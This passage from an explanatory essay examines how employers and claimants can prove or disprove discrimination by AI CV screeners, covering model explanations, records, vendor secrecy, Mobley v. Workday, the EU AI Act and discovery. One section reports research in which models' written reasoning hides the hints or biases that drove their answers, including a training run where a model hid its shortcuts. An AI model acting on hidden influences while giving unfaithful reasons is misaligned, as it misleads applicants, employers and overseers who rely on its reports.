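Someone must also decide which other facts should change with the one being tested. If the applicant had not taken a break, she would probably have two more years of experience. An employer that deletes the break without adding the experience would understate how much the break hurt her application, but adding the experience would mix the effects of two criteria.

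When the only change is a sign of sex, the counterfactual is a paired test on one person.

### Reasons that a language model writes

An employer that screens CVs with a language model can prompt it for reasons. The model might output that the applicant "lacks recent experience with large clients". This is easier to read than an attribution and looks like something a recruiter would write.

An employer could ask a model why it rejected an applicant, but the model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, by predicting which words should come next. Given the CV and the rejection, it can write a justification that fits both, whether or not that justification describes what caused the rejection. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This working is somewhat better evidence because the model can use it when answering, but other things in the CV can still affect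 the answer without appearing in the working.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it.

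These rates give a rough idea of how little a judge should infer when the written reasons do not mention sex. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that sex did or did not influence a decision. If the model mentions a real influence 25% of the time and never invents one, the probability that sex played a part, given that the reasons don't mention it, is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.43

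The employer would have lowered the judge's estimate from 50% to 43%. The experiment used models that are now old and tested hints in a quiz rather than names on a CV, so the true rate for a current screener could be quite different, and the employer would have to measure it.

Written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the models could not use a hint without working through it in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. This is encouraging for people who want to catch a model planning something complicated, but much less useful in a discrimination case, because a model can favour one name over another without writing out any reasoning.

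Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why.

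Vendors of hiring software could easily make the same mistake on purpose. No employer wants a screener that writes "she may be about to have a baby", so vendors have an obvious reason to train the model never to write such things. The Google example suggests that the model might then learn to leave the reason out while still acting on it, and an employer who read the explanations would think the problem had gone away.

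### Hiring models that do not mention their bias

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models which applicants to interview, and changed the names on the CVs to signal race and sex. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate mostly worked. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of either preference and justified the decisions on other grounds.

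The preference showed up in a paired test but not in the explanations. An employer could have read thousands of these explanations, found no mention of race, and still had no good reason to believe that race played no part.

Karvonen and Marks also found signals for race and sex inside the models whose internals they could access. Neutralising these signals reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every case, which is further evidence that the models were using them. This kind of work could eventually yield better explanations than asking the model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which few employers have.

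*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unmentioned influences without specifying them in advance. A language model suggests features that might matter. The software then adds or removes each feature in real cases and flags those that change decisions but are not cited in the written reasons. In hiring, lending and university admissions, this method found influences such as race and sex, and some the researchers had not expected, such as fluency in Spanish. Fluency in Spanish may be closely related to ethnicity, so an employer would want to know about its influence before a claimant's expert did.

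Even given these experiments, a reason that a model writes may be true. The applicant may lack recent experience with large clients, and that may have counted against her. But a true reason can still be incomplete, which is a problem for an employer that bears the burden of proof. The employer can improve its position by adding a large client to her CV and running the system again. If the CV now passes, the reason was a real one, but if it still fails, the employer should not rely on that reason.

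### Would an interpretable model solve the problem?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should not use opaque models for important decisions, even with explanations. She proposes models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the model works. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions.

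One of her examples is a rule that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous crimes. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

The rule also uses sex explicitly, so a defendant could see at once that it treats a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19. An employer that used such a rule to choose staff could hardly deny direct discrimination. Because an interpretable model makes discrimination easier to find, a deployer can prove its case more cheaply if the model is fair and will probably lose sooner if it is not. This gives the law a good reason to favour interpretable models, although interpretability does not make a model fair.

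Being able to read a model's criteria does not justify them. If a scorecard deducts 12 points for a career break, an applicant who took one knows exactly how much it lowered her score. The employer must still prove that people who took breaks do the job less well, and the scorecard is not evidence of that.

CVs also pose a practical difficulty because they are free text. An employer could use a language model to extract facts, such as years of experience, and then apply a scorecard to them. Anyone could check those facts against the CV. But if the model also rates each applicant's "leadership" from one to five, the opaque judgment has only moved to an earlier step, and the scorecard would make it look more objective than it is.

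People may also overlook a transparent model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate flat prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better. But they were less able to notice and correct its large errors, apparently because they had too much information. An employer should therefore not assume that recruiters who can see the screener's points will catch its mistakes.

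Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong when a screener uses a few structured facts. An employer that chooses an opaque model for such a task should at least compare it with a scorecard, because the opaque model will be harder to defend and may be only slightly more accurate. It is less clear that an interpretable model could replace an opaque one for long free-text applications.

### Managers also give unreliable reasons

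Defenders of AI systems can fairly reply that people are bad at explaining their decisions too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left got 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

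Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) is closer to the CV case. People who evaluated applicants for police chief adjusted their idea of what the job required to suit the male applicant's qualifications, which let them give a respectable reason for preferring him. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's sex.

People can also lie about why they made a decision. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after staff discriminated against credit-card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames and gave false reasons for refusing them. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* describes how the staff's internal messages exposed the false reasons.

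Courts accept managers' reasons as evidence even though they can be wrong, so it would be odd to exclude a model's reasons merely because they can be wrong too. But courts also let lawyers test those reasons. A lawyer can ask a manager why a man with the same career gap got an interview, then compare the answer with emails, notes and the man's CV. Even a sincere reason is not a complete defence, because people can discriminate without realising it, as Lord Nicholls recognised in the British case *Nagarajan*.

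Cross-examining a language model would be much less useful than cross-examining a manager. The model retains no memory of the decision, and if somebody gives it the file and asks again, it will generate a new justification. However, a claimant can have the model score the same CV a hundred times with one fact changed, which would be impossible with a manager. If the deployer kept the model version and instructions it used, the model's stated reason may be easier to check than a manager's. Otherwise, the court can neither question nor test the explanation and should give it very little weight.

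American law may be too generous to employers here. Many federal courts hold that an employer's reason is not a pretext if the employer honestly believed it, even if it was wrong. An employer that sincerely trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation from its AI screener could try to rely on this rule. If the employer had never tested the screener's explanations, the claimant could argue that its belief was unreasonable, and experiments such as Karvonen and Marks's would support her. In Britain, a sincere belief would not be enough once the burden of proof had shifted to the employer.

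### What an explanation adds to group figures

A faithful explanation can show why one woman failed, which pass rates cannot. It might show that the screener misread a date and recorded a career break that never happened. If she did take a break and the explanation identifies it as the reason, she knows which criterion to challenge and can suggest dropping it.

The explanation cannot replace evidence about group disadvantage, job performance or fairer alternatives.

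A person who receives an explanation may still be unable to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who learns that she had too little credit history but cannot check how the lender assessed it. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 in which they had none. These figures exaggerate the effect of access. Stewart classified the cases alone, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation, which is already a sign of a good case. Stewart also accepts that the figures almost certainly reflect which disputes reach a court. Still, they fit the experience of CK, who won a ruling in 2019 and was still trying to get a proper explanation six years later.

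Individual explanations become more useful for proving group disadvantage when they are added up. Suppose the employer runs the same attribution method on all 1,500 rejected applicants and finds that a career break is the main reason for 240 of the 800 women (30%) and 70 of the 700 men (10%). This suggests where much of the gap in pass rates comes from, which neither the pass rates nor any single explanation could show. The employer would have to compare every applicant with the same reference group, because switching from people who narrowly passed to typical successful applicants could change the main reason for many of those 240 women from "career break" to "old training".

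## What records the deployer holds and what only the vendor holds

Testing or explaining a past decision requires knowing what input the system received and which version was running. An employer that built its own CV screener can keep records of both. If it bought the screener, it can record the inputs, the outputs and its own settings, but the vendor holds most of the evidence about the model itself.

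### What the deployer can keep

The employer should save each CV and the text the screener extracted from it. Software that converts a PDF to text can drop a date or run two jobs together, which could make an applicant appear to have a career break they never took. The employer should also save the score, the result, any written reasons, the date and the model version. If the screener is a language model, the record should include the exact instructions and the setting that controls how much its answers vary.

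Two customers of the same vendor may in effect be using different systems. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, the company Mobley is suing, says each customer switches on and configures Workday's AI features. An employer that keeps no record of its settings may be unable to say whether a feature was on when the claimant applied.

Recruiters' overrides also affect the impact ratio. If recruiters reinstate 20 of the men the screener rejected and 5 of the women, the totals rise to 320 men and 205 women, and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.64. Without a record of these overrides, the employer could not tell that its own staff had widened the gap. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. Better evidence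 would be a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to intervene, the events that should trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened.

The employer can also keep the pass rates for each group, the memo explaining the purchase and the results of its own tests. It should save test results case by case, because overall accuracy percentages don't show which applicants a model got right. The comparison between the current model and model A, for example, depended on that information.

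These records take little storage. At 100 kilobytes each, 2,000 CVs come to 200 megabytes. Most of the work is protecting the personal data and linking the records so that an expert can go from one applicant to the right version and instructions.

### What stays with the vendor

*AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026*, by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, lists what American claimants will ask for: the model's inputs, training and validation documents, impact analyses, records of human overrides, and correspondence with the vendor. An employer that bought its screening tool can produce the last three. It may know only some of the inputs, and the vendor has the training and validation documents.

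The training data could show whether the model learned from biased past hiring decisions. The weights, the numbers that training produces, would let an expert look inside the model for signals of an applicant's sex, as Karvonen and Marks did. The vendor's internal tests may show that it knew about a gap, and its change history would show which version was running on a given day and why the vendor replaced it.

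Sometimes the vendor doesn't have all of these records either. Many hiring products send CVs to another company's language model, so the employer's vendor may hold only its own instructions and tests. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue in *Mobley* and trained them on different data.

Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Training data can include information about other customers' applicants, and competitors would like to see the tests. But a vendor that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to withhold bad test results.

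### A police force that could not check its software

The English Court of Appeal considered a vendor's secrecy in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had used facial-recognition software to compare faces in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this on several grounds, including the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics.

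An expert for Bridges explained that such software can be less accurate for some groups, but could not assess this product without details of its training data, which the manufacturer kept confidential. One of the manufacturer's employees said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but nobody outside the company could check that.

The force had figures for the people the software had matched to the watchlist, but it deleted everyone else's images almost immediately to protect their privacy. It therefore did not know how many people of each sex or race it had scanned, and could not calculate error rates for each group.

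The court held that the force had breached the duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but the force could not delegate its duty. The breach stood even though an officer checked each match before acting on it.

Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. A private employer does not owe the public sector duty, so a claimant could not win against one on this ground alone. But a private employer has much the same problem once the burden of proof shifts to it, because it cannot prove anything with a test that the vendor will not disclose. The university in the Proctorio case had this problem with the vendor's study.

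A privacy safeguard such as deleting the images can destroy the figures needed to check whether a system treats groups differently. The force could have run a separate test with volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, and an employer can keep group totals after it deletes individual CVs.

### Why a past decision may be impossible to rerun

A deployer usually reaches a commercial model over the internet, so it has no copy of the model. The vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name. Some vendors let customers stay on a dated version, but they eventually retire it. If the claim arrives after that, the employer may still have the CV, the instructions and the score but be unable to run the same screener again.

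The vendor may still have the old model. Anthropic, for example, said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models. That makes a rerun possible in principle, but a customer has no right to one unless its contract grants it.

Even the right version of the model may not reproduce the decision. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and small differences in how the servers process a request can change an answer. The vendor may also have changed its hidden instructions to the model since the decision. If the screener ranks applicants against each other, the expert also needs the other CVs in the batch. For a borderline applicant, reruns may show only that her CV passes 40 times in 100.

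An employer might instead offer a test of the replacement model, but finding no bias in the new model would be weak evidence that the old one had none. Suppose the employer runs the 2,000 saved CVs on the new version and 1,860 (93%) get the same result as before. The other 140 results have changed, as many as changed with the applicant's name in the earlier paired test, so a bias of that size could have disappeared between the two versions.

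The employer can avoid most of this problem by testing each version while it is in use. It could also choose a model with downloadable weights, store the file and rerun it years later.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Claimants would have less trouble getting a vendor's evidence if they could sue the vendor. Mobley, whose applications through Workday's platform all failed, is trying to sue Workday.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that it only supplied software and was not covered by the discrimination statutes. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the task of rejecting or advancing applicants to its tools. He was rejected for one job less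 than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m., which suggested that no person had made the decision. The judge did not accept that Workday was also an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers.

At the hearing, she had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who bought it did not know. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Unless the vendor could be liable as an agent, nobody would be. The example is a good argument for vendor liability, since a vendor that knew what its tool did would otherwise escape.

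The ruling on vendor liability was preliminary. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the intentional discrimination claims, so the case now concerns disparate impact. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed. Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) reports that she also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. In September the claimants asked for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes.

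On 10 November Workday opposed this request and asked the judge to end the collective age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the claimants had obtained no age data. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

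Some of these arguments may succeed, but much depends on who keeps the records. An applicant cannot know whether a feature scored her unless Workday or the employer tells her. The comparison between employers is weak evidence, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. Pass rates for each group, with the features on and off, would be much more informative.

The judge is due to hear the claimants' request and Workday's on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday or any of its customers can justify a disparate impact. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups, and it may have to produce those tests if the case goes to trial. Employers would also benefit from seeing them, though they cannot easily rely on help from a vendor that blames its customers' decisions.

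### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems, including CV screeners, to document much of what they now keep to themselves. Their technical documentation must describe the system's design, its training data, the tests for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, and later changes. According to the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, the vendor must keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years. The Act gives the deployer no general right to it.

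The deployer gets the instructions for use instead. These must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, as well as how well it performs for particular groups where appropriate. If the instructions give no figures for women, an employer is on notice that it needs its own.

The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. The vendor must keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period. When a CV screener runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control all the logs. The Act doesn't say that a screener's log must contain the CV or the score. The logs are meant to help people detect risks and monitor the system, so a log that meets the requirement might be useless for reconstructing one rejection.

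Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is exempt, though it will often need a data protection impact assessment for a CV screener. Either document can record what the deployer knew and which risks it considered at the time.

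None of these duties applies to CV screeners yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends in August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore launch a screener in November 2027 and sell it for years without these duties. However, vendors update AI products often, and the parties may well dispute whether a new model counts as a significant change.

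An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen CVs could legally become the system's provider, because it is using the product for a high-risk purpose. It would then have to document a model that it cannot inspect. The amendments oblige the original vendor to help with documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms could be enough.

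Complying with the Act will not by itself defeat a discrimination claim. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, describes the Act as product-safety law that regulates bias as a technical fault and leaves discrimination to equality law. A system that meets official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, but that presumption does not extend to whether its effects are justified. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update.

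### California, Colorado and New Jersey

California gives testing the clearest role in a defence. Its employment regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since 1 October 2025, make "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of them, relevant to a claim or defence. This includes the quality, scope and date of the testing, its results and what the employer did about them. An employer that found the gap of ten percentage points and did nothing could therefore be worse off for having tested, while one that switched to model A would have good evidence in its favour.

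The regulations require employers to keep relevant records for four years, including the data that an automated system used or produced and any data used to customise it for that employer. Testing is not a complete defence under the regulations.

Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI law, SB 24-205. A deployer that followed the law's requirements, including a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Harris Beach Murtha notes that the law's start date was later delayed. In May 2026 the state appears to have replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, documentation and human review. The replacement seems to have removed both the duty of care and the presumption. The presumption would have helped a deployer only against the state attorney general,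 and a rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law.

New Jersey has applied its existing discrimination law to algorithms instead of writing a separate AI statute. Its Division on Civil Rights issued guidance on this in January 2025 and adopted general rules on disparate impact that December. Testing can help an employer there, as elsewhere, by supplying facts about the system's effects and business value, but it gives the employer no formal presumption.

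New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the results has been published. An audit may pool several employers' data, so a good published ratio may not match the outcomes for a particular employer's applicants.

### Logs that expire before the claim

Rules on keeping records and rules on bringing claims come from different laws, and nobody designed the periods to match.

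| Type of claim | How long the deployer must keep records | Time limit for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Job application, France | At least six months for AI Act logs, once that duty applies | Five years after the discrimination comes to light |
| Job application, Germany | The same | Normally two months to complain to the employer, then three months to sue |
| Job application, Britain | No general period | Three months, which a 2025 Act extends to six |
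| Job application, US federal law | One year for employment records | 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state |
| Job application, California | Four years | Three years to complain to the state agency |
| Consumer credit, US federal law | 25 months | Five years |

Suppose a French employer buys a new screener that is subject to the AI Act's logging duty, and the screener rejects a woman's job application on 10 January 2028. The employer keeps the log for six months and deletes it in July. In September a trade union publishes figures showing that the screener passes far fewer women than men, and she sues in November. Her claim is well within the time limit, but the log was already gone two months before she had any reason to suspect discrimination.

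In Germany, the short deadline means the employer would normally hear from her while it still had the log. An American employer whose vendor wipes everything after 180 days could lose the log four months before a 300-day deadline. Deleting it that early might also breach the federal rule that employers must keep relevant records for one year and, once someone files a charge, until the dispute ends.

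Large cases need older records. The classes proposed in *Mobley* cover six years and hundreds of employers. Workday is the only defendant, so the employers may have lawfully deleted many of the early records.

A missing log hurts the side that has the burden of proof. A French employer that has to disprove discrimination may lose for lack of evidence, while an American applicant who has to prove a disparate impact may be unable to do so. European deployers therefore have a good reason to keep records for longer than six months. Data-protection law limits how long they can keep personal data, but defending legal claims is a valid reason to keep it. The employer should base the retention period on the time limit for bringing a claim, write down the reason, and restrict access to the files.

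### What to put in the contract

The employer has most influence over the vendor before it signs. Harris Beach Murtha recommends terms on the features the system uses, cooperation with audits, the retention of records and access to validation evidence. To be useful in court, these terms need to be specific:

- The vendor gives 60 days' notice before it changes or retires a version, so that the employer can finish its tests.
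- The vendor keeps old versions for as long as a claim is possible, and reruns saved cases on request.
- The employer can export complete logs in a format that other software can read.
- The vendor supplies its test reports with the number of people in each group, and lets the employer show them to a court and its experts.
- The vendor provides a witness who can explain the system.

A vendor's promise to pay the employer's damages is useful, but it isn't evidence about the screener. The employer could still lose a case it would have won with better evidence, even if the vendor then covered the damages.

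Small employers will struggle to get such terms. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and the company is unlikely to negotiate separately with each one. But a vendor could prepare one evidence pack for all its customers at little extra cost, and an employer comparing two similar products could choose the one that comes with a pack.

### An evidence file for the CV screener

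The file below is for an employer that uses a vendor's model on standard terms. The costs are based on the earlier figures of a penny per run and £25 an hour for recruiters.

| Item | What it would help to prove | For the employer |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 CVs, the extracted text, scores and results | What happened to the claimant and to similar applicants | Easy |
| Instructions, settings, pass mark and version | Which system made the decision | Easy |
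| Recruiters' overrides, with reasons | Whether people or software caused the gap | Easy |
| Men and women passing at each stage | Whether there is a group disadvantage | Easy |
| The same figures for ethnicity, religion or disability | The same, for those groups | Costly |
| Purchase memo and rejected options | The aim, and why other options would not do | Easy at the time, impossible afterwards |
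| Paired test, with every CV also rerun unchanged | Whether signs of sex affect the result | Easy (6,000 runs, £60), impossible once the version is gone |
| Recruiters' review of 200 rejected CVs | Whether the screener loses good applicants | Easy (20 hours, £500) |
| Validation study against job performance | Whether scores predict good work | Costly |
| Vendor's full test reports and change history | What the vendor tested, and what changed | Costly: needs a contract term |
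| Access to the old version after its retirement | Whether the decision can be repeated | Costly, and impossible if the vendor refuses |
| Training data and weights | Where a bias came from | Impossible, except for some open models |

If a rejected woman claimed direct discrimination, an employer with only the easy items could show how the screener treated her CV under a man's name, how she compared with men who had similar experience, and whether a recruiter had looked at her application. The employer could not explain where a preference in the model came from, but it would not need to if the tests found no preference.

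Against a claim of indirect discrimination, the easy items might do more harm than good, because they would document the gap between 300 men and 200 women. The employer would then need the validation study and evidence about alternatives. Deleting the pass rates would be unwise, since the claimant may be able to reconstruct them from the CVs, and a court may ask why they disappeared.

The paired test is most worth doing early because it costs about £60 per version, and the employer may be unable to get the same evidence after the vendor retires that version.

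## How courts and outsiders can check the evidence

An employer can run the £60 paired test on its CV screener and report that names made no difference, but the claimant has little reason to believe the result because the employer chose what to test and which results to show. Vrije Universiteit faced the same problem with the vendor's unpublished study of Proctorio, as did South Wales Police with the manufacturer's assurances about its training data. Such evidence would be more convincing if an outsider could check it, but companies seldom want to give outsiders access to their models or their applicants' data.

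### Needing evidence to get evidence

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews how discovery has worked in disputes over AI and older automated systems. It finds that claimants often have to explain why they need access to a system before the company must grant it, but they cannot explain this without already knowing something about how the system works.

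The claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* have met several obstacles to getting evidence. They asked for data from any bias tests of Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature. Workday replied that the feature was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The claimants pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical tests for bias in the same feature, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Workday also withheld its internal audits as confidential legal work because its lawyers had directed the audits. It said that the records of who applied and who advanced belonged to its customers. The customers told the claimants to get the records from Workday, whose servers held them.

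An American employer generally cannot rely on an audit in court and also withhold it as legal advice. An employer that wants to use a bias test as evidence should therefore keep it separate from the tests its lawyers run in confidence.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and claimants usually lack: the model, the data, the internal documents, the logs, expertise, computing power, and the software needed to run tests. Having one can partly make up for lacking another. A claimant who never sees the screener's weights could still learn a lot by running the screener many times, if she had the employer's instructions and a sample of CVs. But the weights would be useless to her without an expert and a computer powerful enough to run them.

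*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) reviews federal rulings since 2015 on requests for evidence about algorithms and AI. Courts granted the request at least in part in 35 cases and refused it in 18. In 11 of the refusals, the requesting party had failed to show why the evidence was relevant. Trade secrets seldom decided the outcome, because a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Many of these disputes were between companies that could afford experts, so the figures may overstate an ordinary applicant's chances. Mahon Scoles thinks claimants have more trouble earlier, when they must state plausible facts before discovery begins.

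Courts often order disclosure for people who can say precisely what they need, but a rejected applicant will struggle to do that. Knowing a single fact about the system can help a great deal. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), people challenging New York parole decisions already knew that the risk-scoring system COMPAS used age, so they could explain why their expert needed its comparison data and statistical models. The court granted access under a protective order.

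### Whether a developer's own studies are enough

TrueAllele is a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. American prosecutors use its results, and defendants have often asked for its source code. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the code, and courts refused to order its disclosure in 21 of them.

*Chubbs*, a 2015 California appeal decision, was one of the refusals. The court reasoned that the defence expert already understood the method from patents and articles, and that validation studies supported it. Much of this evidence came from Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

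A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that TrueAllele's maker or law-enforcement bodies had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version used in the case was also newer than any the studies had tested. By then 18 courts had turned down similar requests, according to Criminal Legal News, but the New Jersey judges gave those rulings little weight because the earlier courts had relied on the same developer's evidence. They ordered the company to produce the code under a protective order. According to the opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, the state's Supreme Court had made a breathalyser manufacturer disclose its code in 2008, and outside reviewers found significant errors.

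The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted far less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him a high risk. He could see his scores, check the criminal record and questionnaire answers behind them, and read the vendor's public guide, but he could not find out how COMPAS weighted those facts or whom it compared him with. The court held that this satisfied his right to due process, partly because studies elsewhere had found the tool reasonably accurate, though nobody had yet completed one in Wisconsin. The court required future reports to sentencing judges to include a written warning about these limits.

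All three are criminal cases, and part of their reasoning does not transfer to a discrimination claim. The judges were deciding whether a scientific method was reliable enough for a trial, or whether a sentence was constitutional. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the New Jersey court as calling code review critical "especially where civil liberties are on the line". A rejected job applicant has no such constitutional rights against a private employer, but she can use civil discovery, which may serve her better, based on Mahon Scoles's figures.

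She would also learn less from source code. The code of a CV screener built on a language model may be short and contain nothing about sex. Any preference for one sex would be in the weights, and the practical way to find it is to run the model.

The reasoning about independence does carry over. A vendor's own study of an older version is some evidence, but it deserves little weight if the vendor will not let anyone repeat it. Access like Loomis had, to his own data and scores, would let an applicant discover that the screener had misread her CV, but not whether a man with the same CV would have passed. In Europe, that gap would hurt the employer once the burden of proof had shifted.

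### A three-part test, applied to the CV screener

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use when the parties disagree about access. It uses ideas that American courts already apply, such as relevance and proportionality.

The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could prove her case without more access, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has. The woman the CV screener rejected would pass this step because she has only a rejection and perhaps a suspicion about career breaks, while the employer and its vendor hold the CVs, the results and the model.

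The judge then works out the minimum access she would need to reproduce the discrimination she alleges. In a similar hiring example, Cen and colleagues suggest the ability to run the system, information on how the employer uses it, such as its instructions, and possibly an anonymised sample of applications. This minimum sets a benchmark, and any larger request must offer at least as much benefit for each pound of risk. The benefit is what she would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. The risk is what disclosure could cost the company, multiplied by the chance that this happens. With invented figures:

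| Request | Benefit | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum | £60,000 | £20,000 | 3.0 |
| The minimum and the vendor's bias tests | £90,000 | £25,000 | 3.6 |
| The minimum and all staff personnel files | £80,000 | £80,000 | 1.0 |

She would get the bias tests but not the personnel files.

In the last step, the company may offer a substitute if it serves her purpose equally well and has at least as good a ratio. If the vendor had retired the screener, for example, the employer might offer its saved paired-test results. Those would be enough if she suspects that the screener reacted to her name, but not if she wants to test whether it reacted to her career break or her hockey captaincy. A company that cares most about secrecy could instead let the court draw an adverse inference.

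The benchmark is the best part of the proposal. It gives her something definite to ask for, and it stops the company from treating every request as a demand for its trade secrets. The arithmetic is weaker, because nobody can estimate these sums reliably and measuring benefit by the cost of imitation has an odd result. Suppose the model cost £50 million to train and there is a 1% chance that disclosing the weights would lose the company all of it. The benefit would be £50 million and the risk £500,000, a ratio of 100, so a request for the weights would pass easily, even though Cen and colleagues expect it to fail. A judge would do better to define the benefit as how much the evidence would add to her case.

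### Letting claimants run the system

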